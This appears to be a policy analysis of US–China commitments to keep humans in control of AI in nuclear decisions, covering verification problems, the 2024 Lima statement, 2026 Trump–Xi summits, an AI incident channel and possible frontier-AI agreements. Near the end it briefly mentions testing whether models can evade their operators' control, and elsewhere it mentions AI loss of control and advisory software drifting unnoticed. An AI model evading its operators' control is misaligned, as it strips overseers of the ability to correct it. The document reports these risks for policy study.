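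None of these features is enough by itself. Visibility achieves little if nobody is ready to impose serious consequences, which is why China could arm the Spratlys in full view of satellites. A standing body can also fail. In 1998 the American and Chinese defence departments agreed to hold regular consultations on maritime safety. Three years later a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance aircraft over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for eleven days. Griffiths (2010), in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, concludes that the agreement apparently did nothing to prevent or resolve the incident. Officials did not hold a special meeting under it until five months after the collision.

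Pedrozo, who worked on the 1998 agreement for the Pentagon, explains why copying the 1972 rules might not have worked any better. The American and Soviet navies both wanted to sail freely around the world, but the United States and China disagree about whether foreign forces may gather intelligence within 200 nautical miles of a country's coast. Most of the Chinese harassment between 2005 and 2009 also came from civilian agencies, which an agreement between navies would not cover. A working body cannot make two sides accept a rule, though it can help them follow one they both accept.

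The withdrawals of 1991 were an exception to the pattern. They produced the largest change in the table without a standing body, proper verification or any penalty. They probably worked because both governments already wanted to get rid of many of these weapons. Meetings, visibility and penalties matter most when one side might gain by breaking its promise.

The Lima statement could belong to either group. It needs little support in peacetime, but its lack of all three features would matter if a crisis made automation tempting. Its design is most like that of the 1985 sentence and the promises about targeting. Those did no obvious harm, but nobody has been able to show that they had any effect.

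These conclusions rest on only six promises. Three features that can each be present or absent make eight combinations, so six promises cannot cover them all. These six are also among the best remembered, either because they seemed to succeed or because somebody broke them in public. A representative sample of the joint statements that Bradley and colleagues collected might show a different pattern.

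Features such as yearly meetings and threats of penalties may also be signs of success more than causes of it, because governments are more likely to adopt them for problems they already care about. The American and Soviet navies were losing aircraft and damaging ships before their 1972 agreement, and might have become more careful without it. Adding a yearly meeting to a promise that neither government cared about would probably achieve much less.

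## Checking whether the promise is kept

A navy captain can photograph a rival ship that comes too close, but nobody outside a nuclear command centre can watch the people inside it make a decision. Human control depends on the software that determines what reaches a leader's screen, the procedures that set who must agree before an order goes out, and the training that affects whether an officer questions the machine or follows its recommendation. Both countries understandably keep all three secret, because an enemy who knew the details could try to fool or block the system.

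### Why inspectors could not settle it

Arms control has mostly dealt with physical objects. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives the example of two missiles that looked the same from outside, although the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Any trained expert could repeat that measurement, but there is no equivalent for AI.

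Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that even very intrusive inspections would fail. An inspector cannot tell what a computer is doing without reading the code that is actually running, and a determined government could disguise the code's purpose. With machine learning, even reading the code is not enough, because what the system has learned is stored in a vast set of numbers that people generally cannot translate into rules. Researchers' methods for interpreting those numbers don't yet give answers that all experts would accept.

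An inspection also covers only the day of the visit. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that some weapons can switch between a mode in which a person authorizes each attack and one in which the software acts alone. A nuclear command system with such a switch could pass an inspection in peacetime and change modes an hour later.

The government that made the promise may not know whether it is keeping it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that software that advises commanders may change its behaviour over time without its operators noticing. In China, false reporting may add to the problem. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), General He Weidong, then one of the country's most senior officers, complained in March 2024 about poor equipment and false reports to the military leadership. The authorities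 reportedly detained him a year later. Corruption in procurement has contributed to faults such as malfunctioning missile silo lids. If Xi cannot rely on reports about such equipment, he may not be able to rely on reports about software either.

### What governments say and buy

Doctrine is the easiest evidence to find. The US Congress declared in its defence act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. According to the Arms Control Association, the Trump administration told members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in May 2026 that it would keep a human in the loop for both informing and executing those decisions. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 says that "all relevant weapons systems" should be under human control, without singling out nuclear weapons.

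Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, takes that return to general language as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and could change. But the drafters may only have reused a phrase China had used at the UN in 2021. Readers can learn from doctrine what officials are supposed to do, but not whether engineers have built the systems to match.

Budgets and contracts are better evidence of what armed forces want. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, which show its priorities for AI in command, surveillance and targeting. But a request does not prove that a company delivered a working product, or show whether an officer can overrule it. The military is also unlikely to advertise its most sensitive projects.

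The United States publishes by far the most about AI in its nuclear forces, with China a distant second. An analyst who counts public examples will find more AI on the American side partly for that reason. Saalman found signs of American AI, in use or under development, in bomber maintenance, diagnostics for the nuclear command network, and management of the warhead stockpile. The number of examples can also mislead, because most of them are some way from the president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In June 2025 Lin wrote that nobody outside government knew how any particular country used AI for any particular task in nuclear command.

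Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, warned in August 2026 that adversaries could use frontier AI to support targeting in ways that "compress decision timelines and increase escalation risks", according to Breaking Defense's *'No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,' STRATCOM chief says* (2026). GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that Correll wanted AI integrated in a way that "preserves human judgment". He also said that the first nation to harness AI responsibly for sensing, analysis, planning and command would gain a "profound, possibly existential advantage". So the command wants both speed and human judgement. In these remarks, he did not say how many minutes an officer would have to question the software's advice, and the two aims would conflict over that time.

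### China's move towards launching on warning

The most detailed public evidence about China concerns early warning. The U.S. Department of Defense believes China probably made progress in 2024 towards an "early warning counterstrike", similar to launching on warning. China's satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then probably confirm the alert. According to a report that Saalman cites, a launch order would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission, China's highest military body, to the launch units, bypassing the joint command between them.

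In December 2024 China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as a rapid counterstrike would require. Such an exercise can prove that crews can fire quickly, but observers can learn very little from it about who or what would decide to launch.

Secret intelligence could in principle reveal more, but others may be unable to confirm it. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with missiles. Korda (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that his team at the Federation of American Scientists, which monitors the silo fields with commercial satellite images, had not found enough evidence to corroborate this. He suggests that the Pentagon may have relied on human sources or intercepted signals. Software is much harder to find than a missile in a silo. A government that learned of a breach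 from a spy might also have to choose between proving it and protecting the spy.

Experts disagree about whether China, like the United States and Russia, requires two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. Korda thinks the Pentagon's description suggests that China is building a system that works this way. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) concludes from Chinese military and technical writings that China probably has no such requirement.

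Richter and Tom point out that Chinese researchers want to use machine learning to combine data from several sensors into a single assessment. This is faster and works better when one sensor is noisy or fails. But an officer who sees only the assessment may be unable to tell whether the satellite and the radar each detected a missile, or whether one bad reading produced the result. They also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, in which the main worry was missing a real attack. In November 2025, a Chinese military university praised the director of a Rocket Force research office for removing security measures that slowed command.

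Korda's interpretation is based on hardware, and Richter and Tom's mostly on research papers. China could have two kinds of sensor without having a two-sensor rule, and its army may not have installed the fusion described in the papers. Richter and Tom admit that they cannot be highly confident. They would change their minds if they saw signs that fused verdicts were only advisory, that separate programs assessed each kind of sensor, or that Chinese leaders were discussing false alarms more. They found few such signs, but China could have these safeguards without publishing anything about them.

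The evidence is more reassuring on whether a machine could launch the missiles by itself. Richter and Tom consider automated retaliation unlikely. In 2021 an expert writing in the Chinese military's newspaper argued against it, citing the false alarms of 1980 and 1983. China therefore seems to be keeping the Lima promise in its narrow sense, but outsiders know little about the quality of the information its leaders would receive.

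### How little one clue proves

Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that China has broken the promise. The analyst then finds a clue, such as an unusual contract, that would turn up in 30% of breaches and 5% of innocent cases.

Out of 10,000 such situations, 500 would be breaches, and 150 of those would produce the clue. The other 9,500 would be innocent, but 475 of them would produce it too. Only 150 of the 625 cases with the clue are breaches, so the analyst should raise the estimate from 5% to 24%. That is enough to cause alarm in Washington, but an innocent explanation is still about three times as likely as a breach.

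The table shows how the result changes with the analyst's starting estimate and the number of clues.

| Starting estimate | Looked for one clue, found none | One clue | Two independent clues | Three independent clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 6% | 27% | 69% |
| 5% | 4% | 24% | 65% | 92% |
| 20% | 16% | 60% | 90% | 98% |

Three independent clues would come close to settling the matter, but fewer than 3% of breaches would produce all three (0.3³ = 0.027). A contract, a news story about the contract and a think tank's summary of the story count as only one clue. Finding nothing lowers the estimated chance of a breach only from 5% to about 4%.

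Two analysts can also look at the same clue and reasonably disagree. One who first put the chance of a breach at 1% would still think it very unlikely, while one who started at 20% would now think it more likely than not. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) describes something similar in the wider nuclear debate. China's secrecy has led some American officials to assume the worst, for instance that China has abandoned its no-first-use policy. In the paper's assessment, such changes are possible but not necessarily the most likely.

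The 30% and 5% are invented, and nobody could replace them with measured rates, because there is no record of confirmed breaches to count. Real clues may be better or worse. But to prove a breach, investigators would need a clue that almost never appears when a country is innocent, such as the launch software itself or a defector who had worked on it.

### What each side could show the other

The example also suggests that voluntary openness could help even if it never exposes a cheat. If the two governments explained their systems well enough that only 1% of innocent cases looked suspicious, instead of 5%, the same clue would raise the estimate from 5% to 61%, and there would be far fewer false alarms.

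Exchanging definitions would be the least intrusive step. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions of how AI might be used in nuclear operations, and no active talks between the major nuclear powers on putting human control into practice. Each government could write a page on what it means by "human control" and which stages of a decision the term covers. Even if the two pages differed, they would show each side which actions the other would regard as a breach, and make it harder to claim a misunderstanding later.

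The two countries could also review the safety of their own nuclear systems in parallel. Su and colleagues say that reviews like the one the United States conducted in 2022 should consider failures of AI models and threats to information security. Neither country would have to show its findings to the other. They could exchange only the questions and the date on which each finished. Lin's criteria for lower-risk uses of AI would make a good list of questions:

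- Do people have time to review the output?
- Can they check it against a clear truth?
- Can the rest of the system work if the AI fails?
- Is there an independent way to prevent the worst consequences?

A country could lie about having done the review. But a review makes a country's own forces safer whether or not its rival does one, so neither side would lose much by going first. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* acknowledges that countries may have no way to verify human control of each other's weapons, and proposes a framework for assessing the risks.

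The two countries would reveal more by describing their procedures. Each could say whether two kinds of sensor must confirm an attack, and whether officers see the separate readings as well as the combined result. That would directly address the disagreement about China's warning system without revealing codes or locations. China may still refuse, because it seems to fear pressure to reveal more about its command system. Saalman suggests starting with particular AI functions, because technical and industry reports already cover these more evenly for both countries than official doctrine does.

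Each country could invite a few of the other's officers to watch a crew handle a false alarm on a training system. The demonstration could be modelled on an accident in November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, which then reported an attack. Lin thinks an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack, since a realistic tape contains exactly what the sensors would report in one. Someone had to look beyond that data to recognise the false alarm. The hosts would presumably pick their best crew, and the visitors could not know whether the real command centre used the same software. But the visitors would still learn whether the other side trains people to doubt what the warning system reports.

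Two governments could also tell each other about their mistakes. Su and colleagues propose hotlines for AI-related military operations, and the incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 might serve the same purpose. A voluntary report of an embarrassing false alarm would be more convincing than another declaration of good intentions, because governments have a reason to hide such mistakes.

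All of this needs China's cooperation. The Pentagon describes the affirmation of human control as the one exception to China's unwillingness to advance talks on reducing nuclear risks. That makes human control a natural subject for further talks, but China may have accepted the statement because it came without any.

### When self-interest is enough

One might reply that this checking is unnecessary. A country that let faulty software start a nuclear war would probably suffer terrible retaliation, so its leaders have strong reason to keep the promise for their own safety. Lin similarly argues that states can manage the risks of their own AI through self-restraint, even though agreements to limit AI would be unverifiable.

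This is a good reply for the final decision in peacetime, because an American president can believe without inspections that Xi would rather make that decision himself. It justifies starting from an estimate as low as 5%.

The reply is weaker for early warning, because waiting for a second sensor, or for an officer to check a verdict, uses up minutes. A government that fears losing its missiles on the ground may think launching too late is the greater danger, and remove the check believing this makes it safer. Its rival would share the consequences of a mistake without having had any say. The Pentagon expects China to keep refining its early warning counterstrike for the rest of the decade, so this choice may still be open.

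Self-interest also can't lead leaders to fix a fault they don't know about, such as software whose behavior has drifted or a false report from a subordinate. It doesn't help either if one side automates because it wrongly believes the other already has. That belief is most likely to spread in a crisis. An analyst who used to put the chance of a breach at 5% before seeing any clues might now put it at 20%, and then conclude from a single clue that a breach was more likely than not. By then it would be too late to arrange a demonstration.

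## Carrying the promise over to the next government

Donald Trump became president again on 20 January 2025, nine weeks after the Lima meeting. He had played no part in the statement and had no legal duty to keep it. Biden's promise could have outlasted his presidency through a law, a standing order, a body of officials that kept meeting, or a successor willing to repeat it. China needed these less because Xi still led the country and chaired the commission that commands its armed forces.

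### Law and standing orders

On 23 December 2024, five weeks after Lima, Biden signed the defence act for fiscal year 2025. One clause makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, whether in how the weapons function, how crews confirm that a message comes from their commanders, or the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. A new president cannot repeal the clause without Congress.

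The clause supports the Lima promise less than the timing suggests. It assumes that a president makes the decision, and it protects the steps that follow, which the Lima sentence leaves out. It also says only what "should" happen, so it doesn't ban any system or withhold any money. In April 2023, Senator Edward Markey and three members of the House introduced a stricter bill that would have denied federal funds to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but that Congress never passed it. Congress had also been working on the defence act for most of 2024, so the clause might well have passed even if Biden and Xi had never met.

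Standing orders are quicker to make and easier to undo. Biden left two relevant ones, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and the October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. Any president can replace such documents without asking Congress, and Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office.

Trump, however, kept Biden's policy of human control over nuclear weapons. His administration's statement to members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in May 2026 used the longer formula from Biden's review.

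But the United States could change its policy without owing China an explanation, because a policy is not a promise to China. Beijing also has no way to tell whether Trump considers himself committed to anything Biden agreed with Xi. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a list of what they had agreed, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Its only mention of nuclear weapons is that Iran should not develop them. China's reports of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, do not repeat the Lima sentence either.

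The Trump administration has independently repeated the substance of the promise, but neither government seems to have made much effort to keep the joint statement in use. Trump has not contradicted the statement either. His administration has opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the Lima statement did not cover those weapons.

### Talks that stopped and talks that continued

The official US–China talks on AI were the closest thing the Lima statement had to a working body, and they stalled before Biden left office. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024, and did not hold a second round in his last eight months. The change of president therefore explains only part of the gap that followed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without such a dialogue.

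The unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua lasted better. According to Brookings (2025), by January 2025 it had continued through two US administrations with fairly stable teams, with another round planned for February in Munich. Its members kept their places when a president left office. They also could not commit a government to anything, which probably made them easier for both governments to tolerate.

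Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue that Washington and Beijing can keep official talks going if they meet regularly, keep the scope narrow and both find the talks useful. One of their models is the 1998 agreement on maritime safety, under which the two militaries did little after their aircraft collided in 2001. The agreement is a better example of lasting talks than of useful ones, though even these talks were interrupted. China suspended the meetings in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024.

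### From Beijing to Washington

In Trump's second term, his first deal with Xi did not feature AI prominently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) begins with Chinese commitments on fentanyl, rare earths and American semiconductor companies.

In May 2026 Trump went to Beijing, the first US president to visit China since 2017. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) opens with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The two countries define that phrase differently, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The leaders also agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, which China announced after the visit. They signed nothing on the subject, as Stan (2026) notes in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

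The two governments have held the dialogue at least once. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that officials were planning the first AI talks of the Trump administration. The talks took place in the United States shortly before Xi's visit in September, as part of the eighth round of trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) carries the Chinese commerce ministry's announcement, which does not describe what the two sides discussed.

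Putting AI under the trade consultations was a change from the Biden years. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the earlier talks for the United States. The trade consultations meet often, which could help the AI dialogue avoid its predecessor's fate. But trade officials do not command nuclear forces, and a tariff dispute could now interrupt the AI talks as well.

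Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government then published an item on AI, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two side by side.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They agree on its "establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
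| Channel for incidents | Agreed to establish one | Agree to establish one |

The texts are otherwise almost identical, so officials had evidently negotiated them together. The difference over the name is odd, because the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China continued to use "AI". The subject is one of eight items in China's text, listed between drug enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas to a zoo in Atlanta.

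The name could matter, because many researchers use "superintelligence" only for a system far more capable than any human. An official reading the American text literally might wonder whether an accident caused by an ordinary AI program counted as an "SI incident". The White House clearly means AI in general, but a future administration that dropped Trump's vocabulary would inherit a text that uses it. The two governments could avoid the problem by describing the kinds of incident they mean.

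The meeting did not produce a formal AI agreement. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that US officials had announced the plan for an incident line before the leaders met. The dialogue and the channel improve on the Lima statement in one respect, by giving officials something to do after the summit, but neither contains a promise about how either country will use AI.

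### What would set off the channel

Nobody outside the two governments knows when officials would have to use the new direct line for alerting the other side to serious incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to establish it. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that, a week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert.

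One outside proposal for the threshold, Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, would include misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and accidental cross-border effects. Clearly hostile acts by either government would go through other channels. Reporting would be voluntary, and officials would exchange routine messages between emergencies so that the line would work when needed.

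Cases are hard when nobody yet knows what has happened. A Chinese expert quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Suppose software from an American company begins breaking into Chinese computers by itself. China sees an attack, and the United States may not know at first whether the cause is a fault, a criminal or one of its own agencies. If officials wait until they are sure the incident is accidental, their warning will come too late to be much use. A workable threshold would therefore have to let them report an incident before they know its cause.

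A voluntary channel without a threshold also makes silence hard to interpret. If China did not report an accident and American intelligence later discovered it, Washington could not claim that China had broken the arrangement, because neither side has said which accidents it must report. A short list of examples of such accidents would help, even without legal force.

It is also unclear whether the channel would cover a mistake by nuclear warning software, which is the case closest to the Lima promise. Bessent spoke of incidents involving each side's models, and the trade officials who run the dialogue would probably not learn of a false alarm in a missile-warning centre until it was over. The two militaries may be better placed to respond. In September they agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to China's Ministry of Foreign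 Affairs. Unless the memorandum mentions AI, both channels could go unused during a false alarm, because each country's civilian officials and military officers might expect the other group to call.

The second round of the dialogue was due in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) linked it to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, but neither China's report of that meeting nor Bessent's later remarks about it mention a dialogue session. The second round may have taken place quietly, as the first did, or been postponed.

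### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at the APEC summit. They appear to have gone beyond the 2024 Lima statement, but accounts differ on how far.

Bessent gave the boldest version in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying the leaders agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He counted the agreement among the main achievements of Trump's trip.

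Trump said he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails" and adds that, according to Trump, the two discussed superintelligence without defining it.

China's version is broader than Bessent's and does not mention the armed forces. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The sentence gives Xi's position without stating that Trump agreed. In the longer Chinese-language report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), Trump proposes more cooperation on farm products, energy and 超级智能 ("super intelligence"). A few lines earlier, Xi uses the ordinary Chinese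 term for AI. The report names four senior officials who attended with Xi, none of them from the armed forces.

| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What people should control | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions, according to Bessent; AI in general, according to Xi |
| American record | White House readout | Remarks by Trump and a television interview with Bessent |
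| Chinese record | Two foreign ministry texts | Xinhua reports, with nothing on military AI |
| Do the accounts match? | Yes, almost word for word | Only on the general idea of human control |

Voice of America noted that Bessent's point appeared in no written statement released after the talks. That does not prove he was wrong, since China's main readout after Lima also left out military AI and its spokesperson added it a few hours later. This time, no such text followed. The leaders may have reached an understanding that they preferred not to write down, perhaps because their armed forces had not yet approved any wording. Or Bessent may have applied Xi's general remark about human control to the military himself. As an American official, he had some reason to present the summit favorably, and nothing published so far rules this explanation out.

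Even if Bessent reported the conversation exactly, it is hard to say what the two countries promised, because he described the agreement in three different ways. A promise covering "any military decisions" would include choosing the target of a single drone. A promise covering only "major military actions" would probably let software make that choice. His third version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", could mean that a person has to start the operation but software may run it from there.

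"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", because a person who approves a recommendation without reading it is still involved. A nuclear strike is surely a major military operation, so Bessent's version covers the subject of the Lima sentence, but it requires less of the human. If officials in either country came to think that Shenzhen had replaced Lima, the nuclear promise would be weaker. A future statement could prevent this by repeating the Lima sentence alongside the new one.

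Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Bessent was also an unusual person to announce it, because the Treasury has no authority over weapons. An order to the armed forces would have to come from the president or the defence secretary, and none is publicly known to have followed.

Separate readouts were already the weakest of the usual forms for an agreement, and an official's description on television is weaker still. A new American president in 2029 could find nearly the same sentence in both countries' records of what Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima, but no agreed sentence on military AI from Shenzhen. China would have nothing to quote from Shenzhen except an interview. The later promise is much wider, since it seems to cover autonomous weapons, which Biden and Xi did not address,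 but a successor would find it easier to forget. In Geneva that same week, the United States was resisting binding rules for those weapons. A voluntary understanding is consistent with that position, but it suggests that Washington wanted the promise to have little legal weight.

### Chip controls and Trump's refusal to regulate

These steps took place while the United States was trying to slow China's progress in AI. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese organizations can rent computing power. The H200 remained the most advanced chip that Nvidia, the leading American designer, could sell to China under licence. Bessent called it Nvidia's second tier and said that China was ordering few of them because it wanted to build its own.

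Experts disagree about whether the controls harm the talks. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, argues that publicly portraying Chinese AI as dependent on theft and loopholes will make technical safety discussions harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would go further and offer to loosen the controls in exchange for a safety pact. Domino Theory reports both views.

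The events of 2026 give Triolo only partial support. Tong Zhao thought China had held back from AI diplomacy under Biden partly in protest at chip controls. Yet in November 2026 Xi met Trump days after a new round of restrictions and repeated his call for human control of AI, so the controls evidently did not stop him from making a general statement. They could still affect whether China shares its testing methods or admits to an accident, because that information might help a rival that is openly trying to stay ahead. A summit cannot show whether they have this effect, but the first few real uses of the channel might.

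Mallaby's exchange would be hard to carry out. The United States can count the chips it sells, but it cannot easily check a promise about Chinese software, and the chips would remain in China if China broke that promise. A gradual exchange would limit the risk, but both governments would have to negotiate safety and chips together, and Bessent insisted that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

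Trump's own statements conflicted. On 24 September, during Xi's visit, he said of superintelligence that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The same day, Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that officials were discussing the guardrails he had ruled out. By 2 October he was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety and announcing a voluntary accord with the heads of six American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Seven weeks later, on a single trip, he talked about joint guardrails and warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts that warning with Xi's call for human control.

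These statements are roughly consistent if Trump's objection is to rules that might slow American companies, since neither an incident line nor a promise to keep people involved in military decisions would do that. Neither measure requires either country to give up an advantage, which is also what made nuclear decisions a suitable subject for Lima. On this reading, he would resist any limit on what American companies may build. But his remarks changed so much in two months that he may not have a settled position, which also makes it hard for Chinese officials to judge how long an understanding with him will last.

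Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, with the future of their countries' tariff truce still undecided. In Shenzhen they had agreed to draw up an action plan for their "constructive" relationship. That plan would be a natural place for the sentence Bessent described, worded so that both governments could publish it, and for the older one from Lima. Repeating the Lima sentence would not require Trump to change policy, since his administration already promises more. But it would mean endorsing something Biden negotiated, which Trump has rarely wanted to do.

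## Applying the same steps to frontier AI

Repeating the Lima sentence would not touch frontier AI. Officials and researchers have proposed other subjects, which suggest seven candidates for a first promise. The two countries could:

- tell each other about serious AI incidents
- keep AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, out of each other's nuclear command systems
- deny dangerous models to terrorists
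- protect model weights from theft by third parties (weights are the numbers a system learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the system)
- share their methods of safety testing
- keep humans in charge of AI research that AI itself carries out
- limit the training of new systems

### How frontier AI differs from a nuclear decision

A president can order a general to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but companies own frontier AI. Xiao, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies, universities and specialist groups understand the risks best but governments have the power to act. Carnegie Endowment (2026) advises Washington to bring developers' expertise into talks with China while remembering that companies have interests of their own.

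Governments can still control these companies when they want to. On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5. Three days later, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access, and the company withdrew the model from the public. The government has since lifted those controls. China already requires developers to register and test their models. Either government could probably make its companies keep a promise, but it might not find out in time if one of them broke that promise.

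Both countries also want frontier AI, but neither seems to want software that launches nuclear weapons. Lonergan quotes Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. A promise that slowed AI development would therefore require each side to give up something it is competing for.

Frontier AI also changes within months. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. The Lima sentence took more than a year to negotiate, and in that time China would pass the level the United States had reached when the talks began. The gap looks smaller in ratings from Stanford University's 2026 AI report, which are cited in Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary. In those ratings, the best American model would beat the best Chinese one in only about 55% of direct comparisons.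 But the ratings reflect which answers users prefer, and a model that writes slightly better answers could be far better at breaking into computers.

### The seven candidates

The first table applies the four tests for a subject that came out of the nuclear case.

| Promise | Do both fear the same outcome? | Can both promise without losing an advantage? | Does it fit in a sentence? | Does each government control whoever must keep it? |
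|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report serious AI incidents | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly |
| Keep AI agents out of nuclear command | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly |
| Deny dangerous models to terrorists | Yes | Not if it restricts open models | Only if "dangerous" stays vague | Partly |
| Protect weights from third parties | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Share safety-testing methods | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly |
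| Keep humans in charge of AI research | Partly | Not if it slows research | Only if it names one step | Partly |
| Limit training | Partly | No | No | Only with new rules |

The second step is to ask which legal form would suit each promise, what the promise would add to existing policy, and whether the other side could check it.

| Promise | Suitable form | What it would add | Could the other side check? |
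|---|---|---|---|
| Report serious AI incidents | Non-binding memorandum | A rule for when to use the new channel | Partly, after the event |
| Keep AI agents out of nuclear command | Joint statement | Cover for a gap in the Lima sentence | It might see an intrusion but not who or what was behind it |
| Deny dangerous models to terrorists | Non-binding memorandum | Little for closed models, much for open ones | Yes for published models, hardly for others |
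| Protect weights from third parties | Separate readouts | Little, since developers want this anyway | Hardly |
| Share safety-testing methods | Memorandum with regular meetings | Knowledge, but no restraint | It could not tell what the other held back |
| Keep humans in charge of AI research | Joint statement | Almost nothing unless it names a step | Hardly |
| Limit training | Treaty | The most | Partly, with inspectors and tracked chips |

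Terrorism looks like the easiest subject. After the May 2026 summit, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep non-state actors from getting hold of powerful models, and Xiao considers this the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. But Chinese developers publish the weights of almost all their models, so anyone, including terrorists, can download them. A serious promise might require China to keep its most capable models private. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see such pressure as a disguised attempt to hold back its industry. The Trump administration also encourages open models, so it would have to change course too.

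Xiao also suggests voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities that both countries consider unacceptable. Breaking into nuclear command systems would be an obvious first entry. If the promise covered only AI agents, the victim of an intrusion would struggle to prove that an agent, not a person, had carried it out. If it covered every intrusion, both countries' intelligence services would have to stop spying on the systems they probably most want to understand.

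A promise to protect model weights does best on the four tests but would add almost nothing. American developers already have strong commercial reasons to prevent theft, and protecting weights serves no purpose once a company has published them.

Sharing test methods could be more useful, although it is an activity rather than a limit. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes exchanging ways to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade its operators' control. Knowing how to test for a dangerous ability can help someone build it, so Sheehan favors sharing techniques that improve safety much more than capability. A technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would probably be worth giving to an adversary. These figures only illustrate the principle, since probably no one can measure safety or capability that precisely.

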